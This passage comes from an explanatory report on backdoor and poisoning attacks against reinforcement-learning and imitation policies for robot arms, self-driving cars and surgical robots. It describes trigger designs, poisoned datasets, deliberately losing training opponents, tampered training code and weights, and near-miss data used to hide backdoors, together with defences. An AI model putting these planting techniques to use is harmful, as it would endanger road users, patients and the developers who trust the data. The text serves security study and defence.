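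### Poisoned demonstrations on physical arms

Two imitation learning studies tested poisoned recordings on physical robot arms. They are relevant to offline RL because one of the nine algorithms tested in BAFFLE was behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning that ignores rewards. The altered observations and actions were enough to plant the backdoor in the behaviour cloning agent, and the trigger cut its performance in Hopper by 86%.

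Zhang and colleagues presented their industrial-arm study at a robotics workshop in 2026 and describe it as preliminary. People controlled the arms remotely to record the demonstrations. The table gives the results by task and arm, each out of 10 trials of the backdoored policy.

| Task | Arm | Correct, no trigger | Dropped the item, trigger present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting screws by colour | FANUC LR Mate 200iD | 8 | 9 |
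| Sorting screws by colour | xArm 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Packing workshop items | FANUC LR Mate 200iD | 10 | 9 |
| Packing workshop items | xArm 6 | 9 | 8 |

Ten successes in ten trials leave a good deal of uncertainty about the trigger's success rate. A trigger that worked 75% of the time would still succeed every time in about one in 18 sets of ten trials. The study also doesn't report how a cleanly trained policy performed, so it can't establish that the poisoning left normal work unaffected.

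Industrial arms reject movements that exceed set limits on speed, torque or contact force. Dropping a screw broke none of these limits, so the controller carried it out like any other movement.

Even after further training on clean demonstrations, the arm never completed the task correctly with the trigger in view. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a filter that runs while the robot works. It detects parts of the image that attract the policy's attention but have nothing to do with the task, and blanks them out before the policy receives them. With the filter, the arm completed all five trials, although the results table also lists one of the five as a successful attack. The filter slowed the arm slightly, from 32 task cycles in ten minutes to 29 on a small onboard computer. It does not blank out the objects that the robot handles, so an attacker could put the trigger on one of those.

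*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) tested a much cheaper arm, the SO-101, which had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. The policy, smolVLA, is a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a written instruction into joint positions. In each poisoned demonstration, the instruction began with the trigger, the made-up word "!Imperio", and every action was the same fixed pose.

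Trained on 320 clean demonstrations, the arm succeeded about half the time when the instruction had no trigger word. Adding one poisoned demonstration did not change that rate, but when the instruction contained the word, the arm still moved and succeeded only 6.7% of the time. With three poisoned demonstrations, success fell to zero and the arm locked into the fixed pose. The word also worked in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although it always came at the start in the training examples.

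Three demonstrations are less than 1% of the data, so a dishonest contributor to a shared dataset would not have to supply much. But the attacker also has to put the trigger word in the robot's instructions later, and a driving policy that receives only camera images takes no instructions.

### What a signature proves

Gong and colleagues recommend that dataset owners publish a hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one record changes the hash, so a developer can recalculate it to check that the download matches what the owner released. The developer has to get the published hash from a source the attacker can't edit, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash will go unnoticed.

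A digital signature solves that problem. The owner signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who breaks into a download server can replace the dataset but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved this exact file, but not that the file is harmless. The attacker in *BAFFLE* may be the publisher, who can validly sign a backdoored dataset. An honest publisher can also sign poisoned data unknowingly if one of many contributors supplied false demonstrations. Similarly, a company that trains a policy on a poisoned dataset can validly sign the resulting weights even though they contain a backdoor.

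Vyas and colleagues cite a backdoor in ordinary software, the compression tool XZ Utils (CVE-2024-3094), as one precedent for their attacks. Someone who had spent years earning a maintainer's role signed the corrupted releases, so checking the signatures would not have revealed the tampering.

Besides a signature, provenance records for a driving dataset would list the vehicle that recorded each trip, the time, the software used and everyone who has edited the recording since. If a contributor later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use these records to find everything that person supplied, remove it and train again. *!Imperio, smolVLA* calls for robotics developers to treat the origin of data as a main concern.

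Provenance could also strengthen the voting methods for offline RL. If all of one contributor's recordings go into the same part of the dataset, that contributor can corrupt only one of the voting policies, however many false recordings they supply. This requires knowing who the contributors are, because one attacker with 26 accounts could outvote 24 honest people. An authentic recording can also be poisonous, because signing camera footage while a car drives protects the footage against later editing, but not against someone staging the scene in front of the camera.

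Someone therefore still has to inspect the data. The poisoned demonstrations in the smolVLA study would be easy to spot, because each one repeats the same image for 15 seconds while the recorded action never changes. A person could watch the whole training set in about 80 minutes. Large datasets pooled from many contributors would take far longer to check, and a careful attacker would make the false recordings look more natural.

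### A training partner that loses on purpose

Some agents learn among other agents, such as opponents in a game or other vehicles on a simulated road. Developers may download policies to control these other agents. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) used such a policy to plant a backdoor in the agent that trained against it, an attack they call a Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB). The downloaded policy makes only legal moves and never reads or changes the learner's observations, rewards or weights. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

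In the junction example, another driver can influence the learning car's rewards just by how they drive. If the car waits three steps for a gap and then crosses, it earns a return of 4.58. If the other driver gives way after one step, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Suppose the other driver brakes twice as a signal, and gives way only if the car responds by creeping forward. The car will learn to creep forward whenever it detects the signal, as long as doing so reduces its return by less than 3.42. The rewards are all correct, because the car really did cross sooner. On a real road, a driver could give the same signal and then not give way.

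In the experiments, the downloaded opponent usually plays to win. Now and then it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. A small network then infers the learner's next four moves from what the opponent can observe. If they match the sequence the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing deliberately. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the learner's fist. Once it has given away enough reward, it goes back to playing to win.

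Liu and colleagues tested this on three two-player Atari games with two learning algorithms. They also compared an ordinary image network (CNN) with one that keeps a memory of earlier steps (LSTM). These are the results for PPO. The last three columns show the learner's return when the opponent uses 0%, 10% or 30% of its steps for the trigger.

| Game | Network | Trigger success | No trigger | 10% | 30% |
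| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in return, with 3% of the data corrupted. The peak success rate comes from one setting, Boxing with an LSTM, and rates in the other main settings range from 31% to 87%. The 80% fall appears only when the opponent spends 30% of its steps on the trigger, and the same Boxing agent's return fell by 18% when the opponent spent 10%.

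The tampering also affects more than 3% of steps. The 3% is the chance that the opponent begins a trigger at any given step of normal play. Each trigger lasts four steps, so about a tenth of all steps belong to one, not counting the deliberate losses that follow.

The attack can be hard to hide because it can lower the learner's performance even when the trigger is absent. In Pong with a CNN, the learner's return without the trigger was 15.3, compared with 18.9 after training against an honest opponent. When triggers were a third as frequent, this return was 18.8, and the trigger still worked 33% of the time.

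LSTM agents were probably more vulnerable because the reward comes several steps after the trigger, and an agent with a longer memory can connect the two. This matters for driving, where a policy may need memory to keep track of vehicles hidden behind others. All the evidence so far comes from games and simple simulations, including a four-player version of Pong and one task with continuous actions.

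Isolating the training machine doesn't help against this attack, since the developer puts the policy there on purpose. A signature would identify the supplier but would not expose the deliberate losses. Training against a variety of opponents also left the learner vulnerable. Liu and colleagues trained an affected agent for another 128,000 steps against honest opponents, but the trigger's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

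Code review is more promising, because the malicious opponent currently needs code beyond a plain neural network to track its rewards and switch between ways of playing. A developer who accepts only weights and runs them in a standard network would block the published version. Liu and colleagues expect that later versions could hide these functions inside the network's architecture.

Training the partners in-house is safer. The researchers built their opponent's normal style of play by letting ten untrained policies compete with one another and keeping the best, and a developer could do the same. This takes computing time but avoids using an outsider's policy, although the simulator and training software must still be uncorrupted.

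### Altered training software

Vyas and colleagues use SLSA, a software security framework, to describe RL development as a supply chain. A developer obtains code or weights, adds software components, trains the policy, then packages and deploys it. The "point of infection" is the earliest stage that an attacker has corrupted. In their TrojanentRL attack, that is when the developer installs the malicious rollout buffer, even though the backdoor appears in the policy only during training.

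An attacker can hide malicious code in the buffer because developers rarely read or modify it. They tend to leave working components alone, since small changes to RL code can ruin training. The malicious version detects a white pixel pattern in the corner of the image and changes rewards to teach the policy the attacker's response. The buffer isn't used after training, so someone inspecting the software installed in a car would find the backdoored weights but not the code that produced them.

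Vyas and colleagues report that TrojanentRL performed about as well as leading earlier attacks in six Atari games. They also claim that it resists every defence based on retraining, but this holds only while the corrupted buffer stays in place.

Attackers have got malicious components onto developers' machines before. In one case that Vyas and colleagues cite, attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to a public software index, and installers downloaded it instead of the genuine package of the same name, which the machine-learning library PyTorch needed. The cases they cite are general software attacks, not RL backdoors.

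Component review can address this route by controlling which code is installed and by checking what it does. A developer can fix the exact version and hash of every package, which stops an installer from quietly fetching a different one. Any corruption already in the approved version would remain, so somebody also has to read the code. Behaviour can be checked too. A rollout buffer, for example, should pass observations and rewards to the learner unchanged, so the developer can record both at the source and compare them with what reaches the learner. As with a suspect simulator, the comparison has to cover the whole training run, and it has to use software from outside the suspect library.

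### Altered weights

Vyas and colleagues call their attack on finished weights InfrectroRL. The attacker needs only the weights and the range of possible input values. Planting the backdoor takes minutes on a graphics processor, while attacks that work through training take hours or days. In the same six Atari games, the attack got past two leading defences against RL backdoors.

Signatures are more useful here than against poisoned datasets, because the attacker changes a file that somebody else has already released. If the original developer signed the weights, the altered copy fails the check. But the attack relies on people downloading the copy from an account with a similar name, and the attacker can sign the copy with that account's own key. The person downloading therefore has to know whose key to expect. Vyas and colleagues also describe AIJacking, in which an attacker takes over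 the old name of a renamed account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone whose code still uses the old name then downloads the attacker's files.

### Isolation and retraining

An isolated training machine has no internet connection and accepts only approved files. This keeps intruders out and prevents a component from changing between review and training. Its protection against the attacks in this section depends on how carefully people check files before approving them.

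If a check fails after training, the developer has to decide how much of the training to repeat. A short period of extra training on clean data takes little computation but is unreliable. Gong and colleagues retrained their poisoned agents on the genuine records that the attack had replaced, for a tenth of the original training time. With the trigger present, average performance changed by only 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% in the four tasks.

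Training from scratch is more reliable because the new weights have never learned the response to the trigger. However, it only works if the developer replaces whatever was corrupted, such as a poisoned dataset or a malicious rollout buffer. A developer who can't tell which item was corrupted has to replace the dataset, the buffer and any borrowed policies.

Few developers start from scratch, though. The smolVLA policy began as a public base model, which the researchers trained on their own recordings. Repeating only that last stage with clean demonstrations would leave any backdoor in the base model, unless the training happened to remove it. A car company may be able to train its own base model, but replacing a suspect driving dataset could mean recording the trips again.

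## What a corrupted policy could do in a self-driving car

Some cars on public roads already run software trained partly with RL. Waymo operates driverless taxis, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company uses RL in a simulator to train its driving software. A separate model, called the Critic, evaluates the driving. Waymo trains large models first, then trains smaller ones to copy them, because the large ones are too big to make real-time decisions in a car. By August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

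Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is also in customers' cars, although a human has to watch it. Tesla's *Article 39* describes the system's core as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. According to the April 2026 release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla upgraded the RL stage of the network's training. The notes don't explain what this stage teaches or how much of the car's behaviour depends on it.

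### Uses still in research

Much of the published research uses self-play, in which a policy trains in traffic made up of copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves, so nobody has to design harder situations by hand. The best-known example is Gigaflow, which trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Its policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this approach with other software, but the resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance. The long-term aim of that work is to drive in the city of Tartu.

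Self-play removes the need for an outside training partner, which could be designed to lose. But all the experience then comes from one simulator, so a corrupted simulator could affect all of it. Good scores in self-play are also weak evidence of safety. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, policies that almost never caused a collision in self-play did worse in traffic that followed different rules.

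Other researchers use RL to refine end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a driving path and usually learn by imitation first. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the path learned from human driving and trains a policy to adjust it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that received RL training and then drove a real vehicle in a demonstration. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a driving policy trained inside a world model and reports that the developers' own road testers noticed better driving, but it gives no figures. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses an approach closer to Waymo's, in which a teacher learns by RL from exact positions and a student then learns to copy it from images.

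A student would learn a teacher's backdoor only if the trigger appeared while the student was copying the teacher. A corrupted simulator could make sure of that by showing the trigger during both the teacher's training and the student's. None of these papers tests this.

### The part of the car that the policy controls

Demontis and colleagues divide driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception works out what is around the car, planning decides where to go, and control operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. RL policies mostly do the planning. In *CLEAR*, for example, the policy outputs points along a path, and a separate controller steers the car through them.

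The target action in such a car would therefore be a dangerous path. The controller would still work correctly, so it would follow that path accurately. A path into the next lane can be smooth, so limits on how sharply the car may steer would not necessarily prevent the maneuver.

The system's design also affects which triggers can work. An end-to-end model receives the whole image, including a sticker on a wall, while a planner that gets only a list of vehicles and pedestrians from a separate perception system never receives the sticker. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warns that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing its rivals' approach.

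Waymo adds an onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. The company calls this layer independent, but also says it is AI-based and uses techniques such as RL, so its training needs protection too. The Driver, the simulator and the Critic all come from one underlying model. If an attacker corrupted that model, the Critic might fail to penalise the behaviour it should catch. This is an inference from Waymo's description, and nobody outside the company can test it.

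### Traffic as the trigger

Stickers don't affect a planner that receives only a list of vehicles, but the planner has to respond to how those vehicles move. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) used this reliance on movement to plant a backdoor in a policy that prevents traffic jams.

On a crowded ring road, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves. Wang and colleagues simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring, where one car with an RL policy could smooth out the waves in about 50 seconds by adjusting its speed. They then retrained the trained policy on 80,000 genuine observation-action pairs and 800 false ones. The trigger was a particular combination of the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. This retraining used no rewards, so the experiment shows what a dishonest supplier of a finished policy could do, rather than how false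 rewards spread.

One version of the backdoor made the car brake and then accelerate at the wrong moments, which brought the jams back. The other was designed for insurance fraud. The attacker, driving in front, slowed down to create the trigger, and the car behind accelerated into them. In many countries the driver behind is at fault in such a crash, so the attacker would look like the victim.

In one run, the car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, about 2.2 metres behind a vehicle doing 2.23 m/s. The car accelerated and hit the vehicle a second later. A clean policy in the same position braked hard and avoided the crash. The attack caused a crash in all 20 simulations with different starting traffic. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy's return was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean policy. The collisions were slow, with a speed difference of about 2.5 m/s at impact. A fraudster could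 use collisions like these, but they are weak evidence about crashes at motorway speed.

A year later, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used another agent's actions as a trigger in *BACKDOORL*, which tested four simulated two-player contests. The trigger cut the victim's winning rate by 17% to 37%. They pointed out that an attacker on a road can drive into view of a car's camera but can't make a landmark vanish from it.

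### Two cars that pass at the same time

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that combines poisoned driving records with a trigger based on how nearby vehicles move. In the simplest version, when two vehicles pass the self-driving car at the same time, one on each side, it suddenly turns left. The attackers' vehicles don't touch the car or do anything illegal.

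The attacker in this study works for an outside company that labels driving data. Such companies are common, and Chen and colleagues note that the public driving dataset nuScenes credits one, Scale AI. The attacker adds false trips, including actions and rewards, to the dataset without knowing which algorithm the developer will use. This requires control over whole records. A worker who only outlines cars in photographs could not do it, because the recorded steering and the rewards would normally come from elsewhere.

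"Two cars pass together" is too vague to generate training examples automatically, so Chen and colleagues wrote their triggers in temporal logic, a formal language for events over time. It has two basic operators:

F[a, b] p = p is true at some moment between times a and b

G[a, b] p = p is true at every moment between times a and b

If p means "the vehicle is in region R", then F[a, b] p requires the vehicle to reach the region during that period, and G[a, b] p requires it to stay there throughout. The rule for the paired pass is

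F[a, b] (vehicle 1 is in R₁) and F[a, b] (vehicle 2 is in R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are areas ahead of the victim in the lanes to its left and right. Suppose the period runs from second 4 to second 5. If the vehicles arrive at 4.2 and 4.8 seconds, the rule is satisfied. If the second vehicle arrives at 7 seconds, it is not.

Software can also score how well a manoeuvre fits the rule. The score is positive if the manoeuvre fits and gets lower the further it misses. Chen and colleagues let simple driving programs control the attackers' vehicles, scored the results and varied the starting positions and speeds until the score was positive. The vehicles therefore moved in ways that the simulator's physics allowed, and nobody had to draw their paths by hand.

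### Why the attacker includes near misses

Agents trained only on the trigger also reacted to situations that resembled it. A car that had learned to turn left when two vehicles passed also turned left when only one passed, because its inputs were almost the same in both cases. These mistaken turns would expose the backdoor on any busy road.

Chen and colleagues therefore added events that resembled the trigger, such as a single vehicle passing, to the dataset and kept the correct driving in those records. The backdoored agents failed to complete 78% to 100% of test drives containing such an event when trained without these records, and 0% to 13% when trained with them.

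Near misses that were too close to the trigger weakened the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues included them, the failure rate with the genuine trigger fell from 100% to 91% on the easy task. They also tried to make the backdoor respond only to vehicles passing at one particular speed, but it still responded at any speed from 25 to 80 mph.

Near misses also mean the attacker has to supply more data. The study reports a poisoning rate of 10%, but it uses as many near misses as poisoned trips, so the attacker contributes about twice that. A developer who looked only for wrong actions would find nothing wrong with the near misses.

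### Results in MetaDrive

All the tests took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The agents received distances to nearby objects, directions to the destination and the car's own speed and heading, and they set the steering and throttle directly. Chen and colleagues call the agents end-to-end, although the agents did not process raw camera or laser data.

The main measure was the share of 100 test drives in which the car failed to reach its destination safely. This differs from the attack success rate, because a car can fail for other reasons or take the target action and still arrive safely. The table gives the results for COptiDICE, an offline RL algorithm, with a sudden left turn as the target action. Each pair gives the backdoored agent's failure rate without the trigger, then with it.

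| Task | Clean agent | Both vehicles pass | One passes, one overtakes | One brakes, one overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 90% |
| Medium | 23% | 15% → 100% | 21% → 89% | 34% → 73% |
| Hard | 18% | 33% → 100% | 29% → 100% | 21% → 56% |

Some of the paper's other tables appear to swap the medium and hard tasks. The paired pass worked best, and the triggers that needed more coordination worked less well. The low failure rates in near-miss traffic suggest that the left turn caused these failures, rather than the presence of two more vehicles.

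A car that fails one trip in five without any attack is far from ready for road use. The results on the medium and hard tasks therefore show that a mediocre driving agent can contain a backdoor. The easy task gives better evidence that the backdoor can stay hidden, because the backdoored agents completed every trip when the trigger was absent.

The attack's effect varied considerably with the algorithm. With BCQ, another offline RL method, 69% to 83% of drives failed when the trigger was present. With behaviour cloning on the hard task, the trigger pushed the car much further from a clean agent's path but did not make more drives fail (31% with the trigger and 35% without it).

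They also tested two methods designed for safer driving. One trains only on trips with few safety violations, but the poisoned trips passed this filter because they were too short to accumulate many violations. The other, called CDT, failed in 65% to 73% of drives with the trigger, compared with 15% to 34% without it. Chen and colleagues suspect that CDT did better than COptiDICE because it chooses its actions partly at random and so sometimes avoids the target action. In ordinary driving, CDT earned less reward than COptiDICE on all three tasks.

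### Smoothing and noise as defences

Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. The first smoothed the recorded actions by averaging each one with its neighbours, which made sudden commands gentler. Smoothing cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the target action was sudden braking, but every drive still failed when it was a left turn. Averaging can weaken a short burst of braking, but a left turn spread over a few more steps still takes the car off the road.

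Smoothing might also teach a car to brake too gently in an emergency, because it softens genuine hard braking in the records too. The published results don't show how smoothing affected ordinary driving.

The second defence limited each record's influence and added noise, as in the differential-privacy certificates. Every drive with the trigger still failed, for both target actions and on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that the poisoned records did not produce unusually large updates, so the limit removed little. The poisoned trips alone made up a tenth of the data, far more than the certificates cover.

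Checking where the records came from looks more promising for this attack. Real recordings of two vehicles passing together would show the victim continuing normally, whereas the false trips all show a sudden turn or stop. A developer could search for similar traffic situations with very different actions and trace those records to their supplier. Near misses make this search harder because they add many examples of correct driving in similar traffic, but they can't remove the contradiction between the real and false records.

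### One second of wrong acceleration

The physics of braking gives a better idea of how severe a crash would be than a failed drive in a simulator, which shows little about severity. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 6 m/s², that is 400/12 = 33.3 metres.

Suppose a backdoor makes the car accelerate at 3 m/s² for one second before it brakes. It covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres in that second and reaches 23 m/s. Braking from there takes another 529/12 = 44.1 metres, so the car needs 65.6 metres in total, almost twice as far as it would without the backdoor. If the car had kept its speed for that second instead, it would have needed 53.3 metres, so most of the extra distance comes from the delay.

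| Time spent accelerating | Distance needed to stop | Speed at 33.3 metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 33.3 m | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 36.4 m | 6.0 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 48.9 m | 13.7 m/s (49 km/h) |
| 1 s | 65.6 m | 19.7 m/s (71 km/h) |

The last column shows how fast the car would hit a stationary obstacle 33.3 metres ahead, just far enough away for the car to avoid it by braking at once. If the car accelerates for one second before braking, it hits the obstacle at almost its original speed.

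A policy that makes ten decisions a second would have to choose wrongly ten times in a row to produce that result. A trigger that stays in view is therefore more dangerous than one that appears only briefly, as the lane-keeping results in *BAFFLE* also suggested. But even one wrong decision turns a near miss into a collision at 22 km/h, which could seriously injure a pedestrian.

These figures also show that a supervising driver has little time to react. A driver who takes a second to notice the acceleration and press the brake gets the result in the last row. An automatic safeguard could react sooner, but would have to override the policy within a few tenths of a second to make much difference.

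### One policy in every car

When a company installs the same weights in all its cars, an attacker who corrupts training once puts a backdoor in every car. How many cars the attacker can then affect depends on the trigger. The paired pass takes two drivers for each victim, so attacking 100 cars at the same moment would take 200 drivers. A printed sign beside a motorway could affect every car in the fleet that passes it.

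A large fleet also makes it harder to keep a common trigger secret. Chen and colleagues checked how often their triggers occur naturally in 50,000 records of real American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Two vehicles passed together in 0.130% of the cases where any vehicle passed another. The figures for the other two triggers were 0.100% and 0.065%, but these are rougher because they were also calculated as shares of all passing cases.

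Chen and colleagues conclude that the triggers are rare enough to stay hidden, but a fleet would encounter them often enough to expose the backdoor. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and something passes each car once every ten miles. If 0.130% of those 100,000 passes set off the backdoor, it would go off by accident about 130 times a week, and the developer would notice cars swerving left for no reason. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, so a trigger would have to be thousands of times rarer to escape notice for long in a fleet of that size.

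An attacker could choose a rarer movement as the trigger, perhaps one involving three vehicles, or an object not normally seen on roads. Chen and colleagues found that triggers with more vehicles were harder to plant at the same poisoning rate. An unusual object is less likely to appear in ordinary traffic by chance, but witnesses and cameras may notice it.

### What crash data would show

A rare trigger would hardly change a fleet's crash statistics. If a fleet has about 100 crashes a year for ordinary reasons, chance alone would move that number up or down by about 10, so nobody could tell from the total that an attacker had caused five more. Waymo reports more than a ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, and a few deliberate crashes could leave a figure like that almost unchanged.

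Individual crash reports could also mislead investigators. In the insurance attack, the report would describe a car that hit the vehicle in front. After a paired pass, the report might describe a car that left the road by itself, because the two vehicles that triggered the crash had already driven away.

The same trigger would precede each of these crashes, though. Suppose it also precedes one ordinary crash in a thousand by chance. The probability of finding it in two or more of 100 ordinary crashes is then about 1 in 200, so two such cases would justify an investigation. Investigators can find the pattern only if the logs include the seconds before each crash and someone compares the movements of other vehicles. If they compare thousands of possible patterns, they will also find some that match by coincidence.

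Replaying the crash gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues put a clean policy in the same traffic and it braked, which showed that their backdoor had caused the collision. A developer could likewise replay a crash log with a policy trained on separate data. They could also remove one of the passing vehicles from the replay and see whether the car still turns left.

If a replay confirms a backdoor, the company can use a software update to withdraw the policy from every car. Restoring the previous version helps only if that version did not learn from the same poisoned recordings.

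None of the developer documents or studies discussed here reports a confirmed real incident caused by poisoned RL in a vehicle. Both movement-trigger attacks on driving policies were tested in simulation, and Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no physical test of such attacks. The closest physical evidence is the small laboratory robot that drove into another robot after training in a corrupted simulator. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a crash caused this way could easily be mistaken for an ordinary driving error.

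## What a corrupted policy could do in a medical robot

Cars with learned driving software already carry passengers, but surgical robots in hospitals still copy a surgeon's hand movements. With the da Vinci, the best-known system, the surgeon works at a console and the instruments follow inside the patient. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 11,000 da Vinci systems were installed and more than 20 million procedures had been performed by the end of 2025, and that learned policies for such robots are not yet in clinical use.

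### How far learned control has reached

Researchers want to automate small, repetitive parts of an operation while the surgeon watches. Most policies that have reached physical robots learned by imitation. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used only simulated demonstrations to train a robot arm to take a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from the surgeon's hand and keep it in place. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a policy for removing an appendix that also learned from demonstrations and then ran in a living body.

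Most RL for surgery is still done in simulators. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) presents a simulator with three example RL tasks: lifting tissue, suctioning blood and scanning with ultrasound. *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026) simulates stitching and cites at least six earlier simulators or toolkits for surgical RL. It also cites a study that used RL for suction and irrigation with the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the da Vinci surgical robot.

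Other medical devices are at a similar stage. Work on RL for steering catheters through blood vessels relies largely on simulators and plastic vessel models. Researchers have also trained exoskeleton controllers with RL in simulation and tried them on volunteers.

Automated insulin delivery is the main case where a machine already acts on patients without a clinician approving each step. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm chooses the dose and a pump delivers it. This poses the same control problem as a robot, though it isn't one in the everyday sense. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review from September 2026, describes RL as part of the newest direction in this field, where established controllers use a model of the patient's body. It reports a pilot trial in which a neural-network controller kept patients in the target glucose range 86.1% of the time, compared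 with 87.5% for an established model-based controller. The neural network may not have been trained with RL, however. According to the review, machine learning is likely to support proven methods in the near term rather than replace them.

### No published attack on a medical RL policy

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have corrupted the training of an RL policy for surgery, catheter navigation or drug dosing. The *SleeperNets* and Q-Incept experiments included no medical task. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) covers many backdoors in robot control, typically tested on general benchmarks such as MuJoCo.

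Any account of how corrupted training of a medical robot would injure a patient is an inference from experiments that each differ from that case. Jin and colleagues attacked surgical policies only after training. Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in physical arms, but these were industrial robots. A third study poisoned simulated treatment records but did not tamper with the policy itself.

### The telesurgery experiments

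In telesurgery, the surgeon and the robot are in different places and the video travels over a network. Jin and colleagues studied an attacker who alters that video slightly before it reaches a learned policy. The attack happens at deployment and requires the policy's weights. The training was not corrupted, and the policies learned by imitating an experienced operator, without rewards.

The researchers tested three policy designs (ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0) on a da Vinci Research Kit arm. In one task, the arm had to move a piece of foam from a soft artificial wound to a container, imitating the removal of dead tissue (debridement). In the other, it had to push a needle through an artificial wound. Nobody operated on a patient or an animal. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials when the attacker only wanted the policy to fail.

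| Task | Policy | No attack | Random noise | One fixed pattern | Pattern computed for each image | Imitation of a lighting change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debridement | ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement | Diffusion Policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement | π0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing | ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing | Diffusion Policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
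| Suturing | π0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Random noise had little effect, so the failures came from the design of the disturbance, not from poorer image quality. Over 620 physical trials, success fell by an average of 61 percentage points, from about 72% to 11%. The abstract gives the fall as 61%, but recalculating from the results shows that this means percentage points. The average covers these attacks and a further set in which the attacker tried to steer one joint in a chosen direction.

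The steering attacks most closely resemble a backdoor with a target action. The most effective one, which imitated lighting changes, shifted the joint's movement by only 0.2% to 4.6% per step on average. But each movement starts where the last one ended, so the small errors accumulated until the arm was well off course.

Two common defences helped only partly. Compressing the images raised ACT's success in debridement from 6 trials to 8 against the fixed pattern, but did not help against the lighting attack. Training the policy on attacked images reduced its success from 9 trials to 3 when there was no attack. Neither result is strong evidence about defending against backdoors, because image compression would not remove a physical object that serves as a trigger.

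A needle inserted at the wrong angle does the same damage whether altered video or altered training caused the error. In the suturing trials, needles snapped, hit the bottom of the artificial tissue or went through only one side of the wound.

### Ten millimetres in half a second

An instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 10 mm if someone takes half a second to stop it. Whether that injures the patient depends on what lies within those 10 mm. If the tip is pressing on tissue with a stiffness of 0.3 newtons per millimetre, the force on the tissue rises by 3 newtons over that distance.

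Jin and colleagues measured how long people took to realize that something was wrong. Nine students from their laboratory watched recordings of attacked debridement trials and pressed a key when they noticed the robot behaving oddly. The next table compares their average times with the half second.

| Time until the stop | Travel at a constant 20 mm/s | Where the time comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
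| 0.5 s | 10 mm | the example above |
| 1.8 s | 36 mm | pattern computed for each image |
| 5.2 s | 104 mm | imitation of a lighting change |
| 6.3 s | 126 mm | one fixed pattern |

The gripper in the experiment did not move steadily away from its proper path, so the measured deviations were smaller, at 12.1 mm, 43.4 mm and 11.7 mm respectively. All three still exceed the 10 mm in the example.

The shortest detection time is a poor guide to how quickly people would notice a backdoor, because that attack visibly slowed the video by computing a new pattern for each image. Jin and colleagues think the slowdown gave the attack away. A backdoored policy runs at normal speed, so observers could judge only by the robot's movement. In the other two attacks, the students tended to press the key after the gripper had drifted off the work area or missed its grasp, when a real patient might already have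 been hurt.

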